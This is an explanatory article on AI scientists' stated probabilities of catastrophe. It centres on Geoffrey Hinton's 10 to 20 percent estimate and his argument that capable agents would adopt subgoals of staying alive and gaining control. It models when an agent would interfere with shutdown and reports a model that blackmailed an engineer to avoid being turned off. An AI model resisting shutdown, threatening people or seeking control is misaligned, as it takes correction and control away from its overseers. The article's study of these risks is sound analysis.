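# Probabilities of AI catastrophe stated by deep learning pioneers and other leading computer scientists

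## The scientists, the question they answer and how to read a stated probability

Since 2023, several of the computer scientists who laid the foundations of modern artificial intelligence have said publicly how likely they think AI is to end in catastrophe. Catastrophe here means human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future, unless the speaker defines it otherwise. Some scientists give a number, others a range, and a few only compare the danger with another one; all of these count here as stated probabilities. Geoffrey Hinton has put the chance at 10 to 20 percent. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with him, says any estimate is a wild guess and thinks the danger "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust", according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*. People who work on AI call such a figure p(doom), short for "probability of doom". Newspapers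 tend to list the figures together, although the scientists have often answered different questions.

### The people

The prize is the Turing Award, named after the British mathematician Alan Turing. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) has given it since 1966, and it comes with $1 million. Hinton, LeCun and Yoshua Bengio received the 2018 award for breakthroughs that "made deep neural networks a critical component of computing", according to the citation reprinted in ACM SIGAI's *AI Researchers Win Turing Award* (2019).

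An artificial neural network is a program made of many simple units with weighted connections between them. A learning algorithm trains the network to recognize cats by going through correctly labeled pictures and adjusting the weights until the pixels of a cat lead to the output "cat" (ACM 2019). Deep learning is this method applied to networks with many layers. Programmers don't write the recognition rules or pick the individual weights, so they cannot simply read off what a finished network has learned. Much of the worry about such systems starts with this problem.

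Hinton studied experimental psychology before he turned to AI. In a 1986 paper with David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams, he showed that backpropagation, which works backward from a network's error to find how each weight should change, lets a network form its own internal representations of data. In 2012 he and two students almost halved the error rate in ImageNet, an image-recognition contest. He shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics. LeCun did his postdoctoral work under Hinton and in the late 1980s was the first to train a convolutional network, a design now standard in computer vision, on images of handwritten digits. He teaches at New York University, was for years the chief AI scientist of Facebook (now Meta), and has since founded the company AMI Labs. Bengio worked with LeCun at Bell Labs in the early 1990s and built up Mila, the AI institute in Montreal. *AI Experts on Catastrophe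 Scenarios*, a collection of quotations on a campaign website, calls him the most cited living scientist. The three share a method and, in part, a workplace history, so differences in schooling don't explain why they disagree.

In 2000 Bengio published a language model that represented the meaning of words as long lists of numbers. Today's large language models, the basis of systems such as ChatGPT and Claude, descend from that line of work. They are neural networks that learn to predict text. Given the start of a sentence, the network assigns a probability to every possible continuation, and training adjusts its weights to make the actual continuation more probable. ChatGPT then goes through a second phase of training, in which human feedback on its answers serves as a reward (ACM, 2025).

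That second phase draws on reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions, receives a reward signal and learns to collect more reward over the long run. Andrew Barto and his doctoral student Richard Sutton developed its foundations starting in the early 1980s and received the 2024 Turing Award for this work. Sutton, now at the University of Alberta, is more prominent than Barto in arguments about humanity's future because he welcomes the prospect of succession, the passing of leadership or control from humans to AI systems. Jürgen Schmidhuber, whose group developed an influential type of network for speech and text, and the roboticist Hans Moravec hold related views.

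Other well-known participants come from different schools. Those who have voiced concern include Stuart Russell of Berkeley, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook; Judea Pearl, who received the 2011 Turing Award for his work on probabilistic and causal reasoning; and Scott Aaronson, a theorist of computation at the University of Texas at Austin. The doubters include Gary Marcus, Melanie Mitchell and Rodney Brooks. Marcus is not, strictly speaking, a computer scientist. Platformer's *The phony comforts of AI skepticism* introduces him as a professor emeritus of psychology and neural science at New York University. Mitchell, of the Santa Fe Institute, studies abstraction and analogy in people and machines. Brooks builds robots and once directed MIT's AI laboratory.

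### How the question became public

Before 2023 few scientists of this standing had attached a public number to the danger. The question existed, but it lived on internet forums. Alexander Kruel ran a series of interviews with researchers about AI risk from 2011 to 2013, which the *‘x-risk’ directory* on Gwern Branwen's website lists among much other early material, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, gave a range in 2011. The nickname is older still. L’Express' *La probabilité que l’IA détruise l’humanité* follows a New York Times article of 2023 in tracing it to a Boston programmer in 2009. The programmer was probably Tim Tyler, in a comment on the forum LessWrong that May. L'Express credits Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who expects superintelligence to kill everyone, with popularizing it. (Superintelligence is AI much more capable than people at nearly every intellectual task.)

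OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. It had a million users within five days and a hundred million a month within two months, according to Halpern's *The Year A.I. Ate the Internet* (2023). Hinton left Google in May 2023, citing his age but also warning that the technology was growing more dangerous, as Harford recalls in *The problem with P(doom)* (2026). Because the industry used his methods, his warning was harder to dismiss than one from a forum. By July, AI experts were asking one another "What's your p(doom)?", half as a joke, and ABC News explained the question to Australians in *AI’s dark in-joke* (2023).

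The largest audience came three years later, in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, and accused the leading laboratories of gambling with people's lives. His post drew over 110 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads an Anthropic team working on how to make AI do what people intend, backed him and put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10 percent. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes two ways of understanding such a figure. Inside a laboratory, 10 percent can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about something without precedent, while people outside hear it as they would a warning from Boeing's head of safety that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. Figures can also change when they are repeated. L'Express attributes a flat 10 percent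 within ten years to Coxon, and if it has Hubinger's statement in mind, it named the wrong speaker and left out "more than".

### Four questions to ask of a number

People who state a probability of AI catastrophe may have different events in mind. If a roboticist tells a radio interviewer, "There's a 15 percent chance that AI finishes us," he may mean that everyone dies, that civilization collapses, or that people live on, perhaps comfortably, under AI systems they can no longer stop or overrule. He may or may not be counting deaths that people cause by using AI as a weapon. ABC News's explanation of p(doom) includes AI that somebody deploys against humanity, while The Spectator's *The AI apocalypse is the least of our worries* restricts the term to a superintelligence that kills all humans in the coming decades.

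This ambiguity is one reason why King (2024), in *Stop talking about p(doom)*, wants people to drop the term. A commenter on King's essay illustrates the problem with an invented conversation. Alice says 90 percent and Bob says 5, so Alice concludes that Bob sees little danger. Both think humans will very likely lose power to AI, and neither expects AI to kill everyone, but Alice's number includes the loss of power and Bob's covers only extinction. They never discuss their real disagreement, which is whether losing power is acceptable in exchange for AI. A contributor to the discussion of *Taboo P(doom)* suspects that the confusion began with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's idea of "existential catastrophe", which includes both extinction and the loss of most of what humanity might have achieved. Prakash Narayanan, a former investment banker, holds a position close to Bob's. Interviewed by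 Shapira in *There’s ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050*, he gives a 5 percent chance that silicon replaces every human body by 2050 and a chance of "literally zero" that doom arrives by then.

A probability of catastrophe is hard to interpret without a time limit. Suppose a professor writes that there is a one-in-ten chance that AI wipes us out, but doesn't say by when. Assume for simplicity that the risk is the same every year. If she means within ten years, the risk is about 1 percent a year, which adds up to 27 percent over thirty years and 65 percent over a century. If she means within a century, the risk over the first decade is only about 1 percent. Few people believe the yearly risk is constant, and most of those who worry expect the danger to be concentrated around the arrival of superintelligence, but the arithmetic gives an idea of how much the time limit matters. Harford reports on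 a project in which AI systems forecast AI disasters. They put the chance of AI killing roughly a billion people at under 0.5 percent by 2030 and under 5 percent by 2050. Without the dates, those two ceilings would look like a tenfold disagreement.

*Under what conditions?* Suppose a scientist says, "If companies build superintelligence with today's methods, I see a 40 percent chance that we lose control of it." This is a conditional probability, the chance of one thing given that another has happened. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, gives the example of an election, where a forecaster can ask whether the Democrats will win or how a win would change the chance of a stock market crash. To get an overall figure from the scientist's 40 percent, the listener also needs the chance that companies build superintelligence with today's methods. If the scientist puts that at 25 percent,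 this route contributes 0.25 × 0.40, or 10 percent, and any risk from other routes is added to that. One reader of King's essay proposed splitting p(doom) this way, into the probability of artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly human breadth of ability) and the probability of doom if it arrives.

A stated probability can also be conditional on what people do. The usual condition is "if nothing changes", which speakers often leave out because it is obvious to them. A scientist who says 40 percent on that assumption but expects governments to step in should give a lower figure for what will actually happen. If people survive because they acted on such a warning, their survival doesn't prove it wrong.

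*Whose view?* The last imaginary speaker is a chip designer, who says, "Left to myself I'd say 60 percent. But people I respect think it's more like 5, so I tell audiences 25." His 25 is a pooled estimate, meaning that he has adjusted his own view to take account of other experts' views. Both figures are honest. A listener who wants one number to act on may prefer the 25, but someone collecting the views of many experts should ask for the 60, because otherwise the colleagues' opinions are counted twice, once directly and once through him. There is no single correct way to pool estimates. The plain average of 60 and 5 percent is 32.5 percent, while the geometric mean of the odds, which some forecasters prefer, gives about 22 percent.

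### A degree of belief

Insurers can price fire insurance by counting past house fires. *Red teaming existential risk from AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, contrasts such base rates with that of human extinction, which is zero, and concludes that estimates of the threat from technology should also start from zero. The contrast is fair, but the conclusion is less so. Any species that can check its own record will find no extinction in it, even if it survived only by luck. And no past century contained a machine more capable than people, so there are no similar cases to count.

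The remaining interpretation treats probability as a measure of how strongly somebody believes something. *What is "p(doom)"?*, an explainer for newcomers, compares it to watching a match and thinking that team A has a 20 percent chance of winning. Even if the two teams have never met, the figure means that the viewer would regard odds of 4 to 1 against team A as fair. At those odds, a dollar staked on A wins four dollars one time in five and is lost the other four times, so over many such bets the gains and losses cancel. The comparison breaks down for extinction because nobody would be alive to collect the winnings. Another weakness, which the explainer acknowledges, is that people's figures change with whatever is on their minds, even when they have learned nothing new. Hinton himself told CNN that anybody who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess".

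Some critics think that this disqualifies the numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, point out that if they claimed an 80 percent chance of aliens landing within ten years, readers would demand evidence. They argue that most probabilities people meet in daily life come from some tested method, so a bare guess seems more credible when it is stated as a percentage. They object that nobody has a validated model for this one event, and that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons. They don't object to forecasting in general (Narayanan advises a large expert forecasting panel). Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* argues that if cardiologists looked at the same scans and gave chances of heart failure from 0.1 to 99 percent, one would begin to doubt the cardiologists.

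The comparison is too generous to AI scientists, who have no scans and no former patients, and who may, like Alice and Bob, be diagnosing different diseases. But the point about authority seems right insofar as a figure given without reasons should do little to change a listener's mind. Forecasts of unprecedented technology may still have value. The philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi has called it baseless to claim that AI will probably outsmart people by 2030, because nobody can say which operations a machine would have to carry out to build a smarter one. Häggström (2026) replies in *Against radical skepticism about future technologies* that, taken strictly, this argument would rule out expecting any invention before knowing how to build it. People who avoid numbers are also still guessing, and their listeners may not notice how much the guesses differ. As the explainer points out, "I'm optimistic"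 can mean a risk below 1 percent to one person and below 20 percent to another.

People can criticize a degree of belief even when they can't check it against an outcome. The simplest test is whether it is consistent with the speaker's other estimates. Nobody can sensibly think extinction is more likely by 2050 than by 2100, or more likely than the broader class of catastrophes that includes it. Someone who gives superintelligence a 50 percent chance, and catastrophe a 50 percent chance if superintelligence comes, must put the overall chance of catastrophe at 25 percent or more. If their public figure is 5 percent, at least one of the three numbers is wrong. Breaking a figure into steps like this also lets a critic accept that superintelligence is coming but dispute the chance that it leads to catastrophe.

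Another test is how the belief responds to evidence. Suppose AI agents evade their overseers in a serious incident, and a scientist judges such an incident three times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that is not. By Bayes' rule, the scientist should then multiply the odds of catastrophe by three. Someone who began at 10 percent, or odds of 1 to 9, moves to 3 to 9, which is 25 percent. Someone who began at 1 percent moves to about 3 percent. Both have reasoned correctly from the same event, and they still disagree because they started from different probabilities. Someone who began at exactly zero stays there whatever happens, which is the problem with Prakash Narayanan's "literally zero" and with a literal reading of the advice to start from a base rate of zero. Readers can reasonably ask what would change a speaker's number and, if it has changed, why. One contributor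 to the Effective Altruism Forum published *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here’s Why* about a year after a post whose title gave 3.38 percent. The two decimal places are not evidence that either figure was accurate.

Some related claims can eventually be checked. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who has spent decades measuring how well experts predict, asks forecasters to define the event and set a deadline, then waits to see whether it happens. Harford observes that waiting is no use with extinction. The project with the AI forecasters therefore also asks about AI disasters that kill a thousand people or cost a billion pounds, because these losses can be counted and may help in estimating the larger risk. It is harder to say whether someone who forecasts the smaller disasters well deserves more trust on extinction. Alexander reports that AI forecasters now match the best humans on traditional questions,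 but that researchers don't yet know how much this skill declines as the questions become stranger.

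## How Geoffrey Hinton arrives at 10 to 20 percent

Hinton at first refused to give a number. In March 2023, while he still worked at Google, a CBS interviewer asked him how likely AI was to wipe out humanity. He laughed and said between "naught percent and 100 percent", then added that it was "not inconceivable". News articles often quoted only the second remark, and a forum user posted *Geoffrey Hinton—Full “not inconceivable” quote* (2023) to restore the context.

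Five weeks later he sounded more alarmed. Ben Lazarus interviewed him for The Spectator's *Geoffrey Hinton, the ‘godfather of AI,’ on the dangers that lie ahead*, meeting him ten minutes after the New York Times announced that he was leaving Google. Hinton said he had always more or less ignored the threat of extinction and now saw "a significant chance" of it. He still didn't want to give a number, but when Lazarus pressed him, he offered what he called a very sloppy summary of the philosopher Blaise Pascal: if there are two alternatives and you understand very little about what is going on, you should say 50 percent.

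Philosophers call this the principle of indifference, and its weakness is that the answer depends on how one divides up the possibilities. If AI either kills humanity or doesn't, the rule gives 50 percent. If the possibilities are that nobody builds superintelligence, that people build it and keep control, or that people build it and everyone dies, it gives 33 percent. The rule also gives 50 percent whatever the time limit, but its answers for the next ten years and the next hundred can both be right only if the last ninety years carry no risk. So the 50 percent is an admission of ignorance and contains very little information about AI.

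In public he soon used a much smaller figure. *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, says that he first put the chance of a catastrophic outcome for humanity at about 10 percent in 2023. In 2024 he explained why he told audiences 10 or 20 percent when he was inclined to say 50.

### His own view and the pooled estimate

Hinton explained his estimate in a question-and-answer session with METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, which published the recording in June 2024. He said he thought the existential risk was more than 50 percent, but didn't usually say so because other people thought it was lower. Taking into account "the opinions of everybody I know" brought the figure to 10 to 20 percent. He also gave a slightly different explanation, saying that he tends to be "slightly depressive" and believes nobody has a clue, which makes 50 percent a good number.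 He moderates that number because other people think we do have some clue.

The 10 to 20 percent is therefore a pooled estimate, and Hinton's own estimate is above 50 percent. He has not published a formula for getting from one to the other, but a simple average shows roughly how it could work. Suppose his own figure is 55 percent and he has four colleagues who each say 5 percent. The average of the five is (55 + 4 × 5) / 5, or 15 percent. With nine such colleagues it would be 10 percent, and with two it would be about 22 percent. With these figures, Hinton has to give his own estimate between 10 and 30 percent of the total weight to get a result between 10 and 20 percent.

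The result depends on the method of averaging, and even more on whose estimates are included. For the same five people, the geometric mean of the odds is 9 percent, just below Hinton's range. LeCun puts the risk near zero, while Yudkowsky thinks catastrophe is almost certain if anyone builds superintelligence. Averaging 0 for LeCun, 55 for Hinton and 99 for Yudkowsky gives 51 percent, barely lower than Hinton's own figure. Hinton must either know many more optimists than pessimists or take the optimists more seriously, and he hasn't said which.

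There is a reasonable argument for deferring like this. People with the same training have looked at much the same evidence and reached other conclusions. Unless Hinton has reason to think his judgment is better than theirs, he shouldn't give it extra weight just because it is his. Averaging also cancels out some of people's errors if those errors are independent. Hinton himself names his temperament as a likely source of error in his judgment.

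Averaging researchers' estimates cancels errors only if the errors are independent, and a colleague who has never thought hard about the question adds a number to the average but no information. Averaging also mixes estimates of the chance of extinction with estimates of the chance of any loss of control. Other researchers also defer to Hinton. One who moves up from 2 percent because Hinton says 10 to 20 is moving toward a figure that Hinton has already lowered to account for the views of doubters.

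How far Hinton should defer to his colleagues depends on which of his two accounts of his own estimate is closer to the truth. If 50 percent only means that he doesn't know, he should readily defer to anyone who knows more, and giving his own figure a weight of a tenth seems about right. But a figure above 50 percent has to rest partly on arguments, such as his point that less intelligent beings rarely control more intelligent ones. In that case, his colleagues' lower estimates should move him only as far as he thinks they might have an answer to the argument. Hinton seems to hold both positions at once, which makes it hard to say whether he defers too much.

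### What the figure refers to

On BBC Radio 4's Today programme in December 2024, Hinton was asked whether he had changed his mind about the one-in-ten chance of an AI apocalypse. He said he hadn't really, and gave 10 to 20 percent. When Sajid Javid, a former British finance minister, remarked that Hinton's estimate was going up, he agreed that, if anything, it was (凤凰网). The Irish Examiner's *‘Godfather of AI’ shortens odds of the technology wiping out humanity* reported this as an upward revision, to a 10 to 20 percent chance of human extinction within three decades.

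The headline overstated the change. Hinton had already given METR the same range six months earlier, so only the time limit was new. The older 10 percent figure is also not strictly comparable, because it referred to a "catastrophic outcome", which is broader than extinction.

The event Hinton was estimating changed again in 2025. In an interview that CBS broadcast that April, he said he unfortunately agreed with Elon Musk that there was a 10 to 20 percent chance "that these things will take over", according to TechSpot. He called it "just a wild guess" and gave no deadline. Fortune has described the estimate as the risk of AI wiping out humans *after* the development of superintelligence, which makes it a conditional probability. If there is a 70 percent chance that anyone builds superintelligence in the period in question, a conditional 10 to 20 percent comes to 7 to 14 percent overall.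 Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?*, a report on one of his talks, gives a 20 percent chance of catastrophic outcomes within 20 years.

Hinton uses the same range for AI takeover and for extinction by that route, though takeover should normally be more likely because people could survive it. He may not be distinguishing the two carefully, which would fit with his phrase "wild guess". Or he may not expect people to last long under AI rule. At a conference held by MIT Technology Review, he suggested that AI might keep people around for a while to run the power stations, and after that, maybe not. If takeover nearly always ends in extinction, the two probabilities should be almost equal. Other scientists who use the word "takeover" may be far more hopeful about what follows it.

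Hinton appeared on the BBC's Newsnight on 9 September 2026, the day after Coxon resigned from Anthropic. NDTV Profit (2026) reports that the presenter, Victoria Derbyshire, asked him if he agreed with Hubinger's estimate that AI had a more than one-in-ten chance of killing everyone in the next ten years. Hinton replied that people had never created beings that might soon be smarter than themselves, and that nobody knew how to estimate such a thing. He said it would be "very foolish" to put the risk as low as 1 percent, and that 10 percent seemed "not an unreasonable estimate". Derbyshire repeated this back to him and he said yes.

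Hinton did not go beyond 10 percent in his answer. The commentary on 凤凰网 reports him as saying that the chance is *higher* than 10 percent, but that was in the question, not his answer. It is also unclear whether he was giving his own view or a pooled estimate. Someone whose own figure is above 50 percent could still call 10 percent "not unreasonable", meaning that a sensible person might hold it. He more clearly rejected 1 percent.

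### The yearly risk

Nearly all of Hinton's statements fall between 10 and 20 percent, but their time limits differ. To compare them, we can find the constant yearly risk that would produce each figure. If the risk is *h* every year, the chance of getting through *T* years is (1 − *h*)^*T*, so a stated probability *P* over *T* years implies *h* = 1 − (1 − *P*)^(1/*T*). For 10 percent over 30 years, the thirtieth root of 0.9 is about 0.9965, so the yearly risk is about 0.35 percent.

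| Statement | Event | Probability and time limit | Implied yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio 4, December 2024 | Extinction | 10–20% in 30 years | 0.35–0.74% |
| Talk reported by Digital Watch | Catastrophic outcomes | 20% in 20 years | 1.11% |
| Newsnight, September 2026 | Extinction | About 10% in 10 years | 1.05% |

Hinton's 10 percent on Newsnight implies a higher yearly risk than his 10 to 20 percent on Radio 4, because it covers ten years instead of 30. If the risk is the same every year, the Newsnight figure works out to 1.05 percent a year, which is about three times the yearly risk at the bottom of the Radio 4 range and about 1.4 times the yearly risk at the top. At that rate, the risk over 30 years would be 27 percent. The Radio 4 range implies a risk of only 3.5 to 7.2 percent over the first ten years. The Digital Watch figure of 20 percent in 20 years fits almost exactly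 with 10 percent in ten.

The constant-risk assumption spreads the danger evenly over the decades, while Hinton expects it to come with superintelligence. Suppose instead that catastrophe has a 15 percent chance of following soon after superintelligence arrives, and otherwise doesn't happen at all. Someone who in 2024 saw a 25 percent chance of superintelligence within ten years and a 75 percent chance within thirty would get a risk of catastrophe of 3.75 percent over ten years and 11.25 percent over thirty. If by 2026 the same person thought arrival was two-thirds likely within ten years and nearly certain within thirty, those risks would rise to 10 percent and just under 15 percent.

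These inputs are invented, but the results fit what Hinton has said surprisingly well. The ten-year risk nearly triples and the thirty-year risk stays between 10 and 20 percent, without the person changing their mind about how dangerous superintelligence is. The constant-risk calculation would have put the thirty-year risk at 27 percent. So Hinton's Newsnight answer may mean only that he now expects the dangerous period to begin sooner.

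### When he expects superintelligence

Until early 2023 Hinton thought that AI smarter than people was decades away, but he now expects it sooner. He told Lazarus that a Google language model called PaLM had shocked him because it could explain why a joke was funny. He had also spent his last years at Google on learning algorithms that could run on brain-like hardware, and these fell further behind backpropagation as the networks grew. He began to suspect that digital networks were a better form of intelligence.

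In the Spectator interview, Hinton said that many people expected AI to overtake humans in "maybe 20 years, maybe five years", as The Spectator Australia also reports. Later, when he received a medal at University College Dublin, he gave even odds for the next 20 years. By April 2025 he was telling CBS that artificial general intelligence could arrive in ten years or less, according to Fortune. On Newsnight, according to 凤凰网's *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026), which relays a Business Insider report, he said that he used to think 30 to 50 years, then 10 to 20, and now perhaps ten or even less, while others expect it much sooner. The article takes these figures to be the time until a catastrophe could happen. They match his forecasts for superintelligence, and Hinton places the two dates close together.

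In a later interview with the Guardian, Hinton rejected the label "doomer" and said that humanity will know within the next decade, perhaps earlier, whether it can manage the dangers, according to iefimerida's Greek report *«Ίσως τελικά η ανθρωπότητα να ήταν καλύτερα χωρίς την τεχνητή νοημοσύνη»*. That is hard to reconcile with a constant yearly risk, because the risk should fall sharply if people manage the dangers and no longer matter if they fail.

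If preparation helps, a shorter forecast should have raised not only the yearly risk but also the conditional probability of catastrophe once superintelligence arrives, because people have less time to prepare. Hinton told the Guardian in October 2026 that people have only a couple of years to adapt to the "alien beings" they are creating. Perhaps he thinks other changes have offset the lost time, or perhaps 10 to 20 percent has become a stock answer that he no longer recalculates. His published remarks don't make clear whether either explanation is right.

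### Huang's objection

Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, told Ezra Klein in a New York Times interview published on 23 September 2026 that all of Hinton's predictions had been wrong and that the 10 to 20 percent estimate was "not grounded on science". Constantin (2026), in *‘We’re creating alien beings’*, reports this criticism and Hinton's answer in the Guardian on 13 October. Geo News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang slams 'AI godfather' over warning* (2026) adds Huang's remark that a claim doesn't become scientific "just because it comes from a scientist".

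Part of Huang's criticism is right, and Hinton had conceded it beforehand. He had called his range a wild guess on CBS, and Axios quotes him telling CNN the same about everybody's estimates. Nobody can derive 10 to 20 percent from an experiment or a model, and Hinton's Nobel Prize doesn't change that. The charge that his predictions have all been wrong can only apply to his other forecasts, since the earliest deadline for this one is 2036. According to Geo News, Huang has insisted that there is virtually no chance of AI causing human extinction by 2030. His deadline is much closer, which makes a low figure easier to defend, but he has no tested method either.

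Hinton replied that he wasn't predicting anything specific. He said you wouldn't get on a bus if you were told it had a 10 percent chance of crashing. Common Dreams' *Godfather of AI Denounces Trump as a ‘Corrupt, Senile Felon’* quotes his next sentence: "The point of giving numbers is to say this is a serious risk."

This claim is more modest than the one newspapers attribute to Hinton, but it still depends on his number. People ride buses, which occasionally crash, because the chance of a crash is tiny, so the comparison works only if the risk from AI is large. Most people would also refuse a bus with a 1 percent chance of crashing, so his advice would hold even if his estimate were ten times too high. That may be why he is so relaxed about the difference between 10 and 20 percent. His advice would not hold if LeCun were right and the true figure were thousands of times smaller. The comparison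 also leaves out what passengers gain from the journey, which for Huang is the main reason to go, and whether they could wait for a safer bus.

It is also unclear how Hinton can know that 1 percent is foolish if nobody knows how to estimate the risk. He would presumably answer, as he told Lazarus in 2023, that confidence in either direction requires knowledge that nobody has. This is a good reply to someone who claims near-certainty without giving reasons. It is weaker against someone who has reasons, because he would then have to address them.

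In reply to Huang, Hinton also said that everyone is going by gut feeling, but that it is interesting that people's gut feelings tend to agree with their financial interests. Nvidia earns its money from rapid AI development, which is some reason to doubt Huang's judgment but doesn't show that he is mistaken. The same concern applies to Hinton's own estimate. He lowered it from above 50 percent to between 10 and 20 percent by taking account of what everybody he knows believes, and many of them have worked for, or hold shares in, the companies that build AI. If money makes their estimates too low, his is too low as well, and he should move part of the way back toward his own view.

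## Hinton's reasons: shared knowledge, subgoals and persuasion

Hinton has an argument for why the danger exists, though his figure of 10 to 20 percent may be a gut feeling. Digital networks learn in a way that brains cannot, so he expects them to become much more intelligent than people. Once they can pursue goals, he expects them to seek control in order to achieve those goals, and to talk people out of interfering. Most of the computer science behind his claim about learning is uncontroversial. The rest of his argument depends on analogies and on a theory of how machines form goals.

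### Mortal and immortal computers

Hinton said in an interview quoted by Fortune (2023) that he had "suddenly switched" his views on machine intelligence in early 2023. The abstract of "Two Paths to Intelligence", a lecture he gave in Cambridge that May, explains why (Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture*, 2023).

A digital computer runs its transistors at high power so that each one is clearly on or off. This wastes energy, but it means two chips of the same type give the same answer when they run the same program. Engineers can therefore save a network's weights, scrap the machine and run the same network on another one years later. Hinton calls this kind of computation immortal. Human neurons, by contrast, are analog and vary from person to person, so one person's connection strengths would be useless in another's brain, and the knowledge they hold is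 lost when that person dies.

Hinton coined the term "mortal computation" in a 2022 paper on a learning method called the forward-forward algorithm. Kleiner (2024), in *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation*, turns Hinton's description into a definition. A computation is immortal if it consists entirely of operations from a fixed list that a whole class of machines can perform, such as a processor's instruction set. Any other computation is mortal. Kleiner argues that if consciousness is a computation, and some conscious animal cannot be programmed, consciousness must be a mortal computation, which counts against chatbots being conscious. Hinton says in Big Technology's *Nobel Prize Winner Geoffrey Hinton on AI* that he believes they already are. His argument about danger doesn't depend on whether they are conscious, because a system that feels nothing could still work out that it needs to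 keep running.

Mortal computation uses less energy. A neuron can multiply by letting a voltage act on a conductance, which takes roughly 256 times fewer bit operations than a digital multiplication, according to Stellar Moments' *Geoffrey Hinton* (2026), an unofficial summary of a lecture he gave at Queen's University in Ontario that January. Hinton worked on brain-like hardware at Google to try to exploit this saving. Digital machines use more power but can share knowledge much faster.

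### How copies pool what they learn

Suppose engineers make 10,000 copies of a network, all with the same weights, and give each copy a different part of the internet to read. Each copy works out how it would change every weight to predict its own text better. The copies exchange these proposals, and all of them apply the average. If copy *i* proposes the change Δ*ᵢ*, all *N* copies move from the weights *w* to

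*w* + (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ*ₙ*) / *N*.

If two copies of a network read different text, and training on it would raise a certain weight by 0.04 in one copy and lower it by 0.01 in the other, both copies raise it by the average, 0.015. The copies stay identical, and each has learned from the text the other read. For a single step of backpropagation, the result is the same as if one network had read everything and then adjusted itself once. People can't do this because a connection in one brain has no exact counterpart in another. Hinton, quoted by Fortune, compared this to 10,000 people who all automatically know whatever any one of them learns.

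People share knowledge through language instead. In the 2025 interview that Digital Watch transcribed, Hinton said a sentence carries about 100 bits, while networks with a trillion weights can share trillions of bits when they average their changes. Conveying just one trillion bits in speech would take ten billion sentences, or about 1,600 years of speaking one every five seconds without a break.

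Averaging fails if two networks have different structures, because their weights don't correspond. Engineers can then use distillation, training one network (the student) to reproduce the outputs of another (the teacher). A language model outputs a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and Hinton puts the number of tokens at 32,000. Being told only the correct token gives the student at most 15 bits of information, since 2¹⁵ is 32,768. The full list of probabilities gives it much more, because the probabilities of wrong answers are also informative. In Hinton's example, a BMW is much more like a garbage truck than like a carrot, and the teacher passes on that similarity by giving "garbage truck" a tiny probability and "carrot" a far tinier one.

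Human teaching resembles distillation with most of the information missing, because the pupil imitates what the teacher says but never sees the probabilities behind it. In the abstract of a later talk, *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* (2023), Hinton calls education "a slow and painful process" and says weight sharing is why chatbots can learn thousands of times more than any one person.

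The comparison in bits overstates the machines' advantage. A trillion bits of weight changes carries less than a trillion bits of knowledge, because copies that read similar text propose similar changes and part of every proposal is noise. A short sentence such as "the bridge is out" can also be very useful to a driver who already understands roads. In a 60 Minutes exchange reproduced by Digital Scholarship, Hinton said that the largest chatbots had about a trillion connections, against the brain's 100 trillion, and still knew far more than a person. But they had also read far more than anyone could in a lifetime. Their greater knowledge is good evidence that digital networks can store more knowledge, but weaker evidence that they will reason better.

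There may also be a physical limit to AI's intelligence. Tim Dettmers, a researcher at the Allen Institute, wrote in late 2025 that the growth of computing infrastructure may slow before it can support superintelligence, according to BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI*. The digital computation that makes neural networks immortal uses a lot of energy, so this is a fair objection, but it doesn't explain why the limit should lie at or below human intelligence.

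### From goals to subgoals

Hinton accepts that learning quickly doesn't make a machine want control. A system that only answers questions could know more than anybody without wanting anything. In the abstract of his 2023 talk, he says that if a digital superintelligence ever wanted to take control, people probably couldn't stop it, so the most urgent research question is how to make sure it never wants to. He also thinks digital minds should be less susceptible to religion and war than people are, because they are immortal and didn't evolve.

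He expects AI systems to seek control because of subgoals, which are aims that a system adopts because they help with another aim. Someone who wants to travel from Switzerland to North America has to get to an airport first, and an AI agent needs the same ability to break a task into steps. Some steps help with almost any task. At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, Hinton said that smart agents will very quickly develop two subgoals, to stay alive and to get more control, according to Harrison Dupré's *The “Godfather of AI” Has a Bizarre Plan to Save Humanity*. He insists that the system would work these out for itself and not have them as instincts.

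How far this goes depends on what else the system cares about. Suppose an agent has a chance *p* of finishing its task if it allows people to shut it down and a chance *q* if it prevents them, and *c* is the weight it gives to reasons against interfering, measured on the same scale. It interferes if *q* − *p* is greater than *c*. An agent that cares only about the task has a *c* of zero, so an improvement from 98 to 98.1 percent is enough for it to interfere. If training has given it a *c* of 0.5, it will allow shutdown in nearly every ordinary situation. The task matters too, since taking over an airline would not help an agent book a flight by noon.

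Hinton's argument shows that *q* is often larger than *p*. To conclude that AI systems will seek control, he also needs *c* to be small in the systems that companies build. He says less about *c*, mainly that companies put hardly any effort into it.

### Models that resist shutdown

When asked in the 2025 interview what worried him most about current models, Hinton told Nicholas Thompson about one that decided to blackmail the engineer who was going to turn it off. He said that nobody had trained it to do that, and that it had absorbed a lot of text from the internet and worked out that blackmail was a good policy.

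Hinton conflates two explanations here. If the model was imitating the threats people make in novels, better training data might help, and he has recommended this. In El HuffPost's *El Nobel que dejó Google avisa*, he asks whether you would teach your child to read with the diaries of serial killers. If the model instead worked out that a threat would serve its goal, cleaner data would help much less, since a clever system could come up with blackmail on its own.

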